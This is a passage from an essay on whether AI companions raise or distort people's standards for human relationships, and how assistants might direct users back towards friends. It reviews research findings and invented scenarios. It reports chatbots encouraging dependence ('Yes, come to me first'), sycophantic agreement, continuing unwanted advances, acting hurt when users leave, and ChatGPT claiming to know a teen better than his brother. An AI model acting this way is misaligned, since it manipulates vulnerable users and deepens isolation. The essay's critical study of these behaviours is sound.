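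AI might also help people practise for conversations with others. One of Yuan and colleagues' interviewees kept running out of things to say to a friend, so he rehearsed with a fictional character who resembled her and found that it helped him organise his thoughts. De Freitas cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used AI companions to practise social interactions. Rehearsing probably helps people more with finding the words than with handling the other person's reaction. For example, practising an apology with ChatGPT may not prepare someone for her sister not replying for three days.

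The experiment in which people gave up AI is mildly reassuring for adults. Participants were seeing more people within two weeks, which they probably would not have been if years of using ChatGPT had seriously damaged their social skills. But they had mostly used it for work and information, and had learned how to get on with others long before it existed. A thirteen-year-old who takes every quarrel to an AI might never learn the skills that Ruth is at risk of losing. These trials did not test that, because they recruited adults or university students.

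## When a higher standard helps a person and when it misleads

If AI raises what people expect from friends and partners, some people may be better off. Someone who has put up with a contemptuous husband for ten years probably expects too little, and a few weeks of talking to something that treats her politely could help her notice that. But someone who comes to think that friends should answer within seconds will be disappointed for no good reason.

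### What people with partners wish for

In *Secret Soulmates*, Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,431 American adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed partner, and another 34% had tried it. Half of these users wished their partner behaved more like the AI, and 56% wished conversations with their partner were more like those with the AI. Among frequent users, the figures were 60% and 68%.

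A man can wish his wife were as patient as an AI and still think she is patient enough, though, so a wish like this doesn't show that his standard has changed. Half may not be a lot, either, since many people presumably wish their partner behaved more like their best friend, or more like the partner did in their first year together. The exact percentages also need some caution, because the share of regular users who find it easier to talk about their feelings to the AI than to people is 68% in the summary and 88% in the main text.

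Willoughby and colleagues then compared the 9% of the sample who often both chatted and role-played with an AI companion to everyone else. The table gives the estimated chance of a high rating for each aspect of the relationship, adjusted for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

| Aspect of the relationship | Frequent AI users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 57% | 49% |
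| Stability | 28% | 42% |
| Communication | 74% | 82% |

The higher satisfaction came only from physical intimacy. Still, if AI had raised people's standards for their partners in every area, frequent users should have been less satisfied, and they weren't. Lower stability without lower satisfaction looks more like the effect of a better alternative. Osborn found something similar among married people who believed in television romance. The lower ratings for communication could mean that these couples communicate less well, or that frequent users judge the same conversations more harshly.

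Participants were surveyed only once, so unhappy couples may have turned to AI instead of AI making couples unhappy. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge this, yet one of their headings is "Secret soulmates decrease the stability of real-life relationships". They also describe the difference in stability as a 46% reduction, but that figure is the reduction in the odds, and the probability is about a third lower.

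Both publishers have a stake in the subject. Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute aims to strengthen family, religion and constitutional government, and the Institute for Family Studies aims to strengthen marriage and family life. These aims may explain why the report treats a less stable relationship as a bad outcome, though they don't make the numbers wrong. Some of these relationships may have been worth leaving, and the ratings can't show which ones.

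### What users say in interviews and on forums

Lai and Cheon (2026), in *Fast-food Intimacy*, interviewed 16 users, mostly women, of an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social app Soul. One woman said that chatting with it had given her a more ideal image of a partner, and that if she couldn't find someone like him she might rather not date at all. But she also disliked that it called her "baby" from the start, and was shocked when it addressed her by a stranger's name. Her ideal seems to be the AI's attentiveness without its blunders, so she would be holding a real boyfriend to a standard that even the AI didn't meet.

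Other users came to expect less of the AI. When one woman told it about a vulnerable moment, it suggested that she buy a virtual ice cream. After the AI forgot what they had told it, some users invested less emotion in it or decided it was a useful tool rather than a real connection.

The 30 people interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* reported changes for better and for worse. One woman said her friends had noticed that she had become calculating and got upset whenever anyone disagreed with her. Her therapist, who had first suggested that she chat with an AI, later advised her not to rely on it too much. Another woman gave her AI the personality of a man who had rejected her, cursed it for his silence, and gradually accepted that nothing would happen between her and the man. A third participant got on better with a real partner after the AI had relieved some stress. A fourth, who had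 left a violent partner, first modelled the AI on that partner, then made it a kinder guide and became calmer and more confident.

According to the paper, AI amplifies whatever the user brings to it, so people who want to grow do so and people who avoid others retreat further. This explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any result, because we could say afterward that anyone who improved was ready to grow and anyone who got worse was already avoiding people. To test it, researchers would have to classify users before they started using AI and then check whether the classification predicted who improved and who got worse.

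Teenagers' accounts are similarly mixed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* drew on 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. One poster felt that a chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another learned from talking to Replika what they did and did not want from a relationship. A third practised romantic conversations with a chatbot character and then told a crush how they felt. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect the writers.

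Like the earlier interviews with companion app users, these accounts can show that a change happens to some people, but not how common it is. People who tried an AI boyfriend briefly and lost interest are largely missing. In the Reddit study, the researchers searched for signs of overreliance and told the model to prioritize passages about dependence and distress, so accounts of these problems were bound to be prominent.

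Such accounts also can't show that AI caused the change. A 22-year-old woman may become pickier about men because she is getting older and has met more of them. None of the accounts describes someone who compares a current partner with an AI, realises that the partner treats her badly, and leaves, which would be the best support for higher standards. The woman who gave up on her crush comes closest, but he had already turned her down.

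### The argument that higher standards do harm

The worry about raised standards has three premises.

1. AI gives people a level of support that other people cannot match.
2. Users come to hold their friends and partners to that level.
3. As a result, they undervalue relationships that are good for them.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *In praise of empathic AI*, an article that mostly favours AI support. They pointed out that, unlike people offering empathy, ChatGPT does not get tired, avoid strangers or prefer its own group. They warned that people might get used to this "indefatigable empathy" and then think worse of the restrained, conditional kind that humans offer. In the long run, this could increase the loneliness that AI was supposed to relieve. They presented this as a risk and had no data on whether it happens.

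Sherry Turkle, who has long studied people's attachments to machines, is more concerned that a machine's companionship comes without demands. Maleki quotes her argument that once people are used to this, "life with people may seem overwhelming". This is the earlier worry that Ruth might come to resent listening to Dan in return.

#### Whether people can match AI

Nobody can be available as often as an assistant. Dan sleeps, works and has a baby to look after. Unlike an assistant, he also has needs of his own. One of the Reddit posters valued a chatbot that served as therapist, friend and partner without asking for anything back.

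But people can do much of what users like about AI replies. The AI's lead in ratings was much smaller when Wenger and colleagues used better human replies. A friend can ask what happened before giving advice, and can let someone finish speaking. AI is also worse than an ordinary friend in some respects, as when an AI boyfriend forgot its users. Friends and family therefore can't match AI's speed, availability or endless patience, but they can match its kindness.

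#### Whether users hold people to the same level

Some users expect people to behave like AI. One interviewee told Maleki that they wanted people to treat them the way AI does, and also said they avoided frequent contact with people. Another always compared the AI's persona with "real-life flaws" and expected people to be like the AI.

Other evidence suggests that people judge humans by a different standard. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports that some participants in research by Rubin and colleagues preferred to wait days or even weeks for a human reply when a chatbot would have answered at once. Someone willing to wait that long does not expect people to reply as fast as ChatGPT. However, agreeing to wait in an experiment is easier than waiting at midnight after an argument, and the participants may not have spent months confiding in an AI.

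Anat Perry, who worked on that research, explained the result by saying that "empathy is hard work" and that people value someone who invests time and effort in listening to them (The Justice, *Psychology department colloquium*, 2026). *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that human empathy changes what the recipient expects of the relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person is. If Dan gets up early to ring Ruth before his shift, she learns something about how he would act if she fell ill next year.

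*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) summarises experiments that support part of this. When people thought a human had put more effort into a response, they found it more empathic and trusted the person more. If people value empathy for what it predicts, a better-worded message from an AI need not make Dan's look worse, since Ruth wants different things from the two. This protection would be weaker with people she barely knows, because she can predict little from their messages, and it would disappear for anyone who wants only to feel better tonight.

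#### Whether the relationships are good for them

If users come to judge their friends and partners more harshly, they are worse off only if the harsher judgment is unfair. Defenders of human relationships often argue that friction is good for people. In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, Desmond Ong says that human connection "requires exposure to real-world disagreement and feedback", and Mark Thornton worries that constant affirmation could alienate people from others.

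The woman whose friends found her calculating shows how a higher standard can mislead. She insisted that her AI had to be on her side, and admitted that she struggled to see that she might be wrong too. If she drops every friend who disagrees with her, she will lose the people most likely to tell her something useful. She also enjoyed bullying the AI and thought she might have a personality disorder, so her difficulties may have begun before she used it.

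Friction is not valuable in itself. A friend who tells Ruth that she was short with her sister creates friction she can learn from. A friend who looks at his phone while she cries also creates friction, but it teaches her only that he isn't listening, and she would lose nothing by refusing to put up with it.

The argument from reciprocity is stronger. Willoughby and colleagues argue that long-term relationships benefit people partly because both people support each other and work through their differences, whereas with an AI only the user's wishes count. ChatGPT can teach Ruth what good support feels like, but using it gives her no practice at deciding what she owes in return. She could correctly conclude that Dan should ask how she is but forget to ask him, and so hold herself to too low a standard.

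### The case for expecting more

People whose partners belittle them often think this is normal, especially if they grew up with it. A higher standard could help them ask for better treatment, look for support elsewhere or leave. Lai gives a small example in her diary of conversations with Soul's AI boyfriend. A stranger she had matched with for a voice chat called her a pig for sleeping so long. She wrote that the AI wasn't very clever but was at least respectful, which is a standard people can meet.

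AI may also take some pressure off friends. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* concedes that asking people for empathy is often an imposition, and that they often respond with unwelcome advice. If Ruth tells ChatGPT about the quarrel for the fifth time instead of telling Dan, he may have more energy to help when she needs him. But the paper predicts that people will stop asking each other for support, and that those who would have given it will gladly leave the work to AI. It expects people to become less kind unless they use AI to reinforce their empathy rather than replace it.

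That prediction seems too sweeping, since people like to comfort those they love and don't treat it only as a chore. But it matters how much Ruth takes to AI. Dan may be glad not to hear about the same problem a fifth time, but if he never hears about it, he won't know that anything is wrong and can't show that he cares.

More hopefully, AI may raise the quality of human support along with people's standards. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform received AI suggestions for improving their messages to people in distress. Raters often found these messages more empathic than ones people had written alone. To learn whether the volunteers had also become better listeners, researchers would need to take the suggestions away and see whether the improvement lasted.

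However, Rubin and colleagues found that people think less of a person's reply if they suspect that AI helped to write it. If Dan lets ChatGPT polish his message and Ruth finds out, she may like it less than his usual "ugh, sisters". He would do better to practise with ChatGPT and then write his own message. Landes and Everett favour this kind of use in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*. Receiving good replies may not be enough to teach someone to write them. Still, someone who has noticed how much it helps when a listener asks a question before offering advice could easily try it with a friend.

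### A partner who mocks distress and a friend who answers the next morning

When Nadia cries about work, her husband, Mark, does an impression of her crying. Her father used to do the same, so she has never thought much about it. One evening she tells ChatGPT about her day and gets a polite question about what her manager said. After a few weeks, Mark's impressions start to bother her.

Ruth messages Dan at midnight about her sister. He answers at eight, apologises for having been asleep, and asks whether she wants to ring him at lunch. After some months of using ChatGPT, this starts to bother her too.

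Thibaut and Kelley's theory describes both changes in the same way. Suppose Mark's support is worth 2 to Nadia, and her comparison level is also 2 because she has never had better. If AI support is worth 7 to her and has a weight of 0.2 in her comparison level, that level rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3, and her satisfaction with Mark falls from 0 to −1. In the earlier example, AI support with the same value and weight lowered Ruth's satisfaction with Dan from 1 to 0.6.

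Nadia's satisfaction falls more than Ruth's because she was used to less. If the theory is right and people give AI similar weight, AI should affect people with low standards most, and some of them have low standards because others have treated them badly. A trial that measures satisfaction would record a larger harm for Nadia than for Ruth, although only Nadia has learned something true. So a fall in satisfaction, like the one Ibrahim and colleagues found with sycophantic AI, does not by itself show that AI has misled anyone.

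Whether a higher standard helps depends on whether it is reasonable. Nadia has learned that someone can hear about her day without making fun of her, which she could equally have learned from a decent colleague. Ruth has learned that a reply can come in seconds, but people can't always reply that fast because they need to sleep. Dan replied kindly and offered a call. If Ruth sees less of him because he took eight hours to reply, she will lose a good friend over a delay that has nothing to do with how much he cares.

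Neither of them should rely on ChatGPT to work out which situation she is in. It has only what she has typed, and a sycophantic assistant might agree that Dan is neglectful as readily as that Mark is cruel.

### A test for a standard

One way to tell a helpful standard from a misleading one is to ask whether a caring person with a life of their own could meet it. This test doesn't excuse Mark from acting as a caring person would, but it does allow for the fact that Dan has a life of his own.

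| What someone might come to expect | Could a caring person with a life of their own do it? |
|---|---|
| Not mocking someone who is upset | Yes |
| Asking what happened before giving advice | Yes |
| Replying within a day or so | Usually |
| Replying within seconds at 2 a.m. | No |
| Taking her side in every quarrel | No, since someone who cares will sometimes disagree |
| Never needing support in return | No |

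The test can also separate the reasonable part of a wish from the unreasonable part. A man interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* liked an AI girlfriend whose unspoken thoughts appeared in brackets, because his ex-girlfriend had always made him guess what she wanted. It is reasonable to want a partner to say what she would like, such as beef tripe for dinner, but unreasonable to expect her to display her thoughts as she has them, since she can't and he probably wouldn't enjoy it.

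A standard that passes the test is possible to meet, but not necessarily owed. A caring friend could drive across town every Friday, but Ruth has no right to demand it. A friend might also be able to meet any one of ten reasonable standards, but not all ten in the same week. The test should therefore apply to Ruth's combined expectations of one person, and some of them may be better spread across several friends.

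People also disagree about what caring looks like. Several of Lai and Cheon's interviewees found instant pet names intrusive because they expected intimacy to grow slowly and with some reserve. Users elsewhere might find the same words affectionate. Festinger's idea that people compare themselves with others like them suggests a practical version of the test. Ruth could ask whether she knows anyone who does what she wants from Dan, and whether that person also has a baby and an early shift.

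AI can also teach people to expect too little. When one of Lai and Cheon's interviewees told Soul's AI boyfriend to slow down, it replied that it was her husband and asked why it couldn't express intimacy. Some of the Reddit posters described chatbots that continued unwanted advances after being told to stop, or that acted hurt when the user wanted to leave. A caring person can stop when asked and let a partner go out with friends. A teenager who learns about romance from such a chatbot may later put up with a boyfriend who does neither.

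## How an assistant can direct users towards other people, and what tests show

When someone tells an assistant about a quarrel, the assistant can try to get them to talk to a person about it too. Designers have suggested many ways of doing this, from including a sentence about talking to friends to having the chatbot stop answering, but researchers have tested only a few. There seems to be no published trial measuring whether people contact someone they know after an assistant suggests it.

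### General reminders and particular people

The simplest method is a general reminder, such as "It might help to talk to someone you trust." The assistant doesn't need to know anything about the user to write it.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) give examples of such reminders in *INTIMA*. They sent four AI models 368 messages of the kind people write when they are growing attached to a chatbot, and labelled the replies. In one message, a grateful user feels that only the chatbot truly understands her. In the quoted passages, Phi-4 mentioned professional counsellors, Claude encouraged her to look after her human relationships, and Gemma did not suggest anyone. o3-mini told her that she deserved support from those around her, but somewhat weakened that suggestion by also saying it was "always ready to listen".

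None of the quoted passages includes a question about whom Ruth might turn to. An assistant could ask her, "Is there anyone you'd normally tell about this?" If she mentions Dan, they can discuss whether he is likely to be awake. Her answer can also reveal that she has nobody, or that the person she would normally tell is the cause of the trouble. The drawback is that she has to tell a company more about her friends.

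*Digital Companionship* (2025) proposes opt-in prompts that would occasionally point out how the chatbot has helped users and present it as an aid to human relationships. This suggestion is untested. Reminding people how helpful the chatbot has been could just as easily make them fonder of it.

### Rehearsing, drafting and explaining

An assistant can also make a conversation easier to start. If Ruth dreads ringing her sister, it can play the sister while she practises, or help her draft a text. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants told an AI how a particular person usually reacted, then asked which wording would avoid upsetting them and how to get out of the conversation if necessary. Another collected facts that would help her family take her feelings seriously. A third was memorising a structure for disagreeing with her family, the closest any participant came to describing a skill they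 could keep using without the chatbot. Many participants disliked the idea of sending an AI's words unchanged.

These are users' accounts, and the study's design encouraged hopeful ones. The scenario about conflict told participants that they were turning to the chatbot "not to take your side" but to steady themselves, which excluded one of the main risks, that the chatbot would side with the user. One man described this happening anyway. He said that ChatGPT's agreement made him more confident in confronting people and that he would suggest they ask the chatbot too, although he also said that an AI had told him he was in the wrong and had to apologise. So this kind of preparation can get two people talking but make the conversation go worse.

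An assistant can also explain why a friend may have answered poorly. If Dan replies only "ugh, sisters", it can point out that he may have been half asleep, or that some people joke when they don't know what to say. This could directly affect Ruth's satisfaction, because a short reply means something different from an exhausted friend than from a bored one. But the assistant would be guessing about a man it knows only from her description, and it could just as easily make excuses for Mark when he does his impression of Nadia crying. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants suggested a safer version, in which the AI offers several interpretations or asks what the user thinks. Nobody seems to have tested whether either version changes how people judge their friends.

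### Linking two people through one agent

Some agents talk to both people in a relationship. For *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships*, Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 pairs of Japanese grandparents and grandchildren who lived apart. For ten days, a chatbot on the messaging app LINE asked each of the 104 people about five short questions a day, on topics like sleep, lunch and plans for tomorrow. For half the pairs, it also passed on news about the other person. When one grandparent said they were at home cleaning the shoe rack, it mentioned that their grandchild had been spending time at home too. People in this group received an average of 12 of these updates.

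| Outcome | With shared news | Without shared news |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparents who described a closer connection | 14 of 26 | 4 of 26 |
| Grandchildren who described a closer connection | 16 of 26 | 6 of 26 |
| Change in closeness on a rating scale | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | Fell | Fell |

The first two rows come from written comments, which 20 people classified without knowing who had received news. The differences are large, but the question was how the connection had changed through the chatbot, which encourages people to think of a change. The standard scale of closeness showed no effect.

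The scale results are also uncertain, because 23 of the 52 grandparents failed a check that they were reading the questions. Mitsuno and colleagues excluded them from the scale results but kept their comments. With only 29 grandparents left, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the scale. The fall in anxiety is little evidence about sharing news, because it happened in both groups and both used a chatbot.

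The researchers did not count calls or visits, so it is unclear whether hearing everyday news from the chatbot, such as what a grandson had for lunch, led grandparents to contact their grandchildren more or less. One grandparent wrote that the news made them want to see their grandchild, but the clearest change in behaviour was that grandparents who received news answered the chatbot more reliably.

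*REMINI* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that two people used together in the same chat. The chatbot, Remini, guided 24 pairs of friends, partners or relatives through a happy memory they shared. After a warm-up, it asked them to tell the story, add details, reflect on it and summarise it. A simpler chatbot, used for comparison, gave only brief prompts to remember something. Mood and closeness improved with both chatbots, but more with Remini, whose users also found each other more responsive and disclosed more.

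This is encouraging because perceived responsiveness is so important to intimacy, and here the other person, not the AI, seemed more responsive. However, the study compared two chatbots, so it can't show whether a pair would do as well with a photo album. All 48 people had also agreed to sit down together and talk about something pleasant. Ruth would first have to persuade Dan or her sister to join in, and a quarrel about money is a much harder subject. It is also riskier to discuss with an agent that passes on news, since Ruth might not want her sister to hear what she tells it at midnight.

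### Limiting what the assistant offers

Other methods have the assistant do less, which leaves more for friends to do. The best evidence is for limiting how much the assistant affirms users. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used less agreeable AIs were more willing to repair a relationship or to take a problem to someone close, and the AI didn't need to recommend a friend. But both studies measured what people intended or preferred, not what they did, and many users like the agreeable version better.

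There is less evidence about limits on time. People saw more of others when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks, but a cap of half an hour a day may not have the same effect. Some of Liu and Ishfaq's participants imagined an assistant that gradually withdrew as they learned to cope. One thought it should stop responding when the same question kept coming up. That might help someone who is going over a quarrel for the fifth time, but it could leave someone else alone at a bad moment.

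*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) offers, as an illustration, a companion that looks like a cloud, helps the user practise social skills, and has a limited life that the user knows about from the start. The design draws on Reddit posts by people who had lost AI companions. Those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more sense of closure, while those who thought a change could be reversed got stuck trying to fix it. This suggests that limits hurt less when users choose them, although people who choose to leave may already have been ready to. The paper does not report a trial of the cloud companion.

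Limiting an assistant's memory involves a trade-off. If it forgets Ruth each night, it may seem to understand her less, which could keep it from competing with Dan. But it also can't remember Dan or ask later whether she rang him.

### How current models respond

Kaffee and colleagues labelled models' replies, counting recommendations to contact other people as one of several boundary-keeping behaviours. All the models they tested encouraged companionship much more often than they kept boundaries. But the models were from mid-2025, and each reply answered a single message, whereas people usually become attached over many conversations.

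*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were free to use in April 2026, in longer conversations. An AI model played the user, in roles such as a recently widowed man of 58. Over up to 12 exchanges, this simulated user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, a loved one or a replacement for other people. Two AI judges, one of them the same model that played the user, scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average score (0.14), and an older, fast version of Grok had the highest (0.99). In one conversation, a Grok model replied, "Yes, come to me first".

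The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Both judges ranked the eight in almost the same order, but the highest average was seven times the lowest according to one judge and 2.4 times according to the other. The judges agreed less about whether a reply accepted the chatbot as a substitute for people, the question that matters most here. Their rank correlation on this was 0.49, just under the minimum of 0.5 that Singh and colleagues had set when choosing measures in a pilot.

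A model can score well on this test without suggesting that the user call anyone, because the test measures what a model accepts. There seems to be no published count of how often assistants now in use ask about a particular friend or help a user contact one.

### Why more suggestions can go with less interest in people

Offering support resources more often may not direct users towards other people. In the 28-day trial with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues used AI classifiers to count how often ChatGPT offered such resources, among other behaviors, in each participant's conversations. The more often it offered resources, the more likely the participant was to choose a chatbot for personal issues at the end of the month, and the less likely to choose a human. This held after the researchers adjusted for participants' preferences on the first day, their assigned topic, and whether they typed or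 spoke.

The offers may have caused this. An assistant that suggests a helpline may seem caring, so users may want to confide in it more. A list of services could also make human help seem more formal than a chat with Dan. The paper's main text does not define "support resources", but the term usually covers helplines, websites and professionals more than friends.

People's need for support could produce the same correlation even if the offers had no effect. Someone whose marriage is breaking down will tell ChatGPT more about her troubles and get more offers of help. She also has less reason to choose her husband as a confidant.

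Suppose 100 participants have a bad month and 100 have a quiet one. ChatGPT offers resources to 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. At the end, 50% of those who had a bad month choose a chatbot, compared with 20% of the others, and the offers make no difference to anyone. Of the 70 people who got offers, 32 choose a chatbot (30 + 2), or 46%. Of the 130 who didn't, 38 do (20 + 18), or 29%. Comparing people who got offers with people who didn't would make the offers look harmful, even though they had no effect.

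The offers could look harmful even if they helped. If each offer made a person 5 percentage points less likely to choose a chatbot, the first figure would fall only to 41%, still well above 29%. Adjusting for preferences on the first day would not solve the problem, because the bad month came afterwards.

This explanation fits the trial's finding that people who shared more problems also moved towards chatbots, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the offers. To test for one, researchers would have to randomise which conversations include a suggestion. Shi and colleagues recommend that assistants encourage emotional users to contact people as well. This is reasonable given how weak the warning is, but they did not test it.

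### How suggestions and reminders fail

A user may hear a suggestion to talk to someone else as rejection. Someone who has just confided in an assistant because she fears being judged may take "Have you thought about talking to a friend?" to mean that she has said too much. In Singh and colleagues' test, the simulated user ended nearly every conversation with Claude Haiku early because the model kept refusing the role the user wanted it to play. Singh and colleagues scored those refusals as good behaviour. A real person who left at that point might ring a friend, but might also switch to a more agreeable app.

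Other users have nobody to turn to. Mitsuno and colleagues cite a Japanese government figure that 61% of older people living alone communicate with others once every two or three days or less often. Telling users like these to contact a loved one may mainly remind them of what they lack. A walking group or a neighbour might be a more realistic suggestion, and reaching that point would probably take several conversations.

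The obvious person to recommend may also be harmful. Nadia's husband, for example, will make fun of her if she follows an assistant's advice to open up to him when she is upset. If a partner is violent, the same advice could be dangerous, and so could a draft message left on a screen the partner can see. An assistant should therefore ask the user how a person usually reacts before recommending them, although it will hear only the user's side.

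If an assistant ends every reply to a sad message with the same sentence about friends, family and professionals, users will probably learn to skip it. They should be less likely to skip a suggestion that appears less often and mentions something they have said, but this too needs testing.

Some US states now require chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, partly on the theory that people who remember this will become less attached. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute the theory in an opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People with AI companions generally know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder could strengthen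 their attachment.

They also argue that a reminder could hurt isolated people by pointing out that the one thing that makes them feel less alone is not a person. In the most extreme cases, they fear it could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own world. They expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to study how to phrase reminders and how reminders affect dependence. They argue from earlier research and do not report a trial, so their paper is a good reason to test reminders but does not show that reminders do more harm than good. A reminder that ChatGPT is software also does not help Ruth reach Dan.

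### Two replies to Ruth at midnight

Suppose Ruth types that she paid for a whole weekend away, that her sister then called her mean, and that she hung up and now can't sleep. She adds that she would normally tell Dan, but he has a new baby and would only make a joke. A poor reply might be:

> I'm so sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are completely valid, and you deserve people who show up for you. I'm always here to listen. Please remember that I'm an AI and can't replace human connection, so consider reaching out to a trusted friend, a family member or a mental health professional.

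A better one might be:

> You'd paid for the whole weekend and then she called you mean, so I can see why you're still awake. You don't have to settle it tonight. Dan may be asleep, but you could leave him a message for the morning: "I had a row with my sister. Could I ring you at lunch? I could do with a proper talk." If you'd rather not involve him, we could work out what you want to say to her.

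The poor reply suggests contacting someone, so an evaluation that counted such suggestions might score it well, but the reply is generic. It recommends a family member to a woman who has just fallen out with one, and a professional when she has mentioned nothing worse than a quarrel and a sleepless night. "You deserve people who show up for you" also hints that Dan has let her down, though he has only had a baby. The closing advice reads like a disclaimer because it comes after the assistant has offered to listen at any hour.

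The better reply starts with what happened, so the mention of Dan is less likely to sound like a brush-off. It suggests contacting him, the person she named, at a time when he can answer. The draft message addresses her worry about the joke by telling Dan what she needs, which gives him a fair chance to meet her standard. She can decline to contact him and still get help, so the reply is useful even if the assistant is wrong about Dan.

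The reply could still fail, because Ruth might feel that writing the message has dealt with the matter and never send it, or Dan might forget to ring. If she had written that Dan makes fun of her whenever she is upset, the same reply would be bad. If she comes back the next night and gets another draft to send to Dan, the suggestion will already be turning into a stock phrase, and it would be more useful to ask her how lunch went.

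## Whether assistants should direct users towards other people

Even if an assistant could reliably get Ruth to ring Dan, it would need a good reason to try, because she opened ChatGPT to talk about her sister and didn't ask for advice on her social life.

### Arguments for and against

The main argument for suggesting other people is that what someone wants in the moment may not be good for them in the long run. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose, most picked the sycophantic AI, but in the three-week trial its users were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one. Some of the people who picked it would probably choose differently if they knew about that result, though nobody asked them.

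One objection to directing users towards other people is that it is paternalistic. Ruth is an adult, and other comforts, such as a novel or a hot bath, don't come with advice to ring a friend. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, suggests a way to separate care from paternalism. It accepts any reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. If Ruth would say on reflection that she wants somewhere to vent and also wants to stay close to Dan, a suggestion to ring him serves a wish she already has, but if she would say that she is happier seeing fewer people, it imposes somebody else's idea of a good life. An assistant has to guess which is true, and asking her would improve its guess.

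Some people sincerely prefer AI to human company. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who treat ChatGPT as a companion. When a model update upsets the relationship, some give it new instructions and others move the companion to another company's platform. They would probably respond the same way to repeated suggestions about human friends. If an adult says she prefers AI, the assistant has a good reason to drop the subject. But many people who confide in AI have no such preference, so hers is a weaker reason never to raise the subject with anyone.

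Companies also gain when people keep talking. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox, because companies market AI companions as sources of connection but design some of them to deepen dependence. The incentive is weaker when users pay a flat monthly price, since every extra message costs the company money, but users attached to an assistant are also less likely to cancel. OpenAI states in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that does them no good.

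Companies can easily state an intention, so their incentive to profit from users' visits is a fair argument for outside rules. It is also a reason not to trust them to design the remedy. A company that profits from Ruth's visits may settle on a sentence about friends and family that protects it from lawsuits but that she never reads.

The argument from scale is that a tiny effect on each person can matter when many people use a product. Suppose that loneliness follows a bell curve and that the loneliest 10% of people need help. If AI use made everyone lonelier by a tenth of a standard deviation (about the difference Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks), the share lonely enough to need help would rise from 10% to 11.9%, or 1.9 million more people for every 100 million users. The calculation assumes that everyone's loneliness rises by the same amount, which is unlikely,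 but it shows why a regulator might be concerned about a change too small for Ruth to notice.

The harms of a remedy also add up across users. If a routine reminder left one user in 1,000 feeling rejected, that would be 100,000 people for every 100 million. The harm from AI use has some experimental support, but nobody has shown that users contact other people because an assistant suggests it. This lack of evidence is a stronger objection to a rule that applies to every conversation than to a single question, which Ruth can answer in a few seconds.

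An assistant knows little about a user's life, so it could encourage them to confide in the wrong person. Asking about the user's relationships first solves part of the problem. Human friends often hear only one side too, but they may have met the other people involved.

### Three policies and three people

An assistant could avoid bringing up other people, bring them up only when a user seems isolated or heavily reliant on it, or bring them up routinely. The best choice depends on the user.

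Joan is 76 and widowed, and on most days she speaks only to the pharmacist. Leo is 14. He tells ChatGPT that he dreads school but tells his parents that everything is fine, though they are kind and would want to know. Priya has plenty of friends and complains to Claude about her boss every Thursday.

| Policy | Joan | Leo | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise it | Keeps the comfort but gets no help finding company | His parents may not find out | Loses little |
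| Raise it on signs of isolation or reliance | Gets a suggestion that fits her life, if the assistant asks about it | May get nothing, since he shows neither sign | Hears nothing, which suits her |
| Raise it routinely | Keeps being reminded of whom she has lost | Gets the suggestion even if nobody has noticed his distress | Learns to skip it |

Joan's evenings with an AI probably replace television rather than friends, so it may do her little harm if the assistant never suggests seeing other people. But she could gain a lot from one good suggestion, such as going back to the choir she mentioned in March.

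The second policy could easily fail Leo, who looks neither isolated nor reliant because he has friends and uses ChatGPT mostly for homework. For someone his age, signs of distress alone should be enough for an assistant to ask whether anyone else knows, and it should need fewer of them than it would with an older user. An assistant could also do worse than say nothing. Shi and colleagues cite Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In those conversations, it claimed to know him more deeply than his brother did.

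However, the assistant doesn't know whether Leo's parents are kind. It would be safer to ask him which adult he would find easiest to tell, and help him with the first sentence, than to assume he should go to his mother.

Priya needs no help, and a routine reminder would reach her about fifty times a year.

For adults, then, the second policy looks best. But it depends on recognising heavy reliance, and such reliance is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

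Suppose 150 of 100,000 users were attached to an assistant, and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 attached users and about 1,000 others, so only about 12% of the people it flagged would be attached. That is far too inaccurate to justify locking people out of their accounts, but it is good enough for asking "Does anyone else know about this?", because someone with plenty of friends can just say yes.

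### What developers have put in writing

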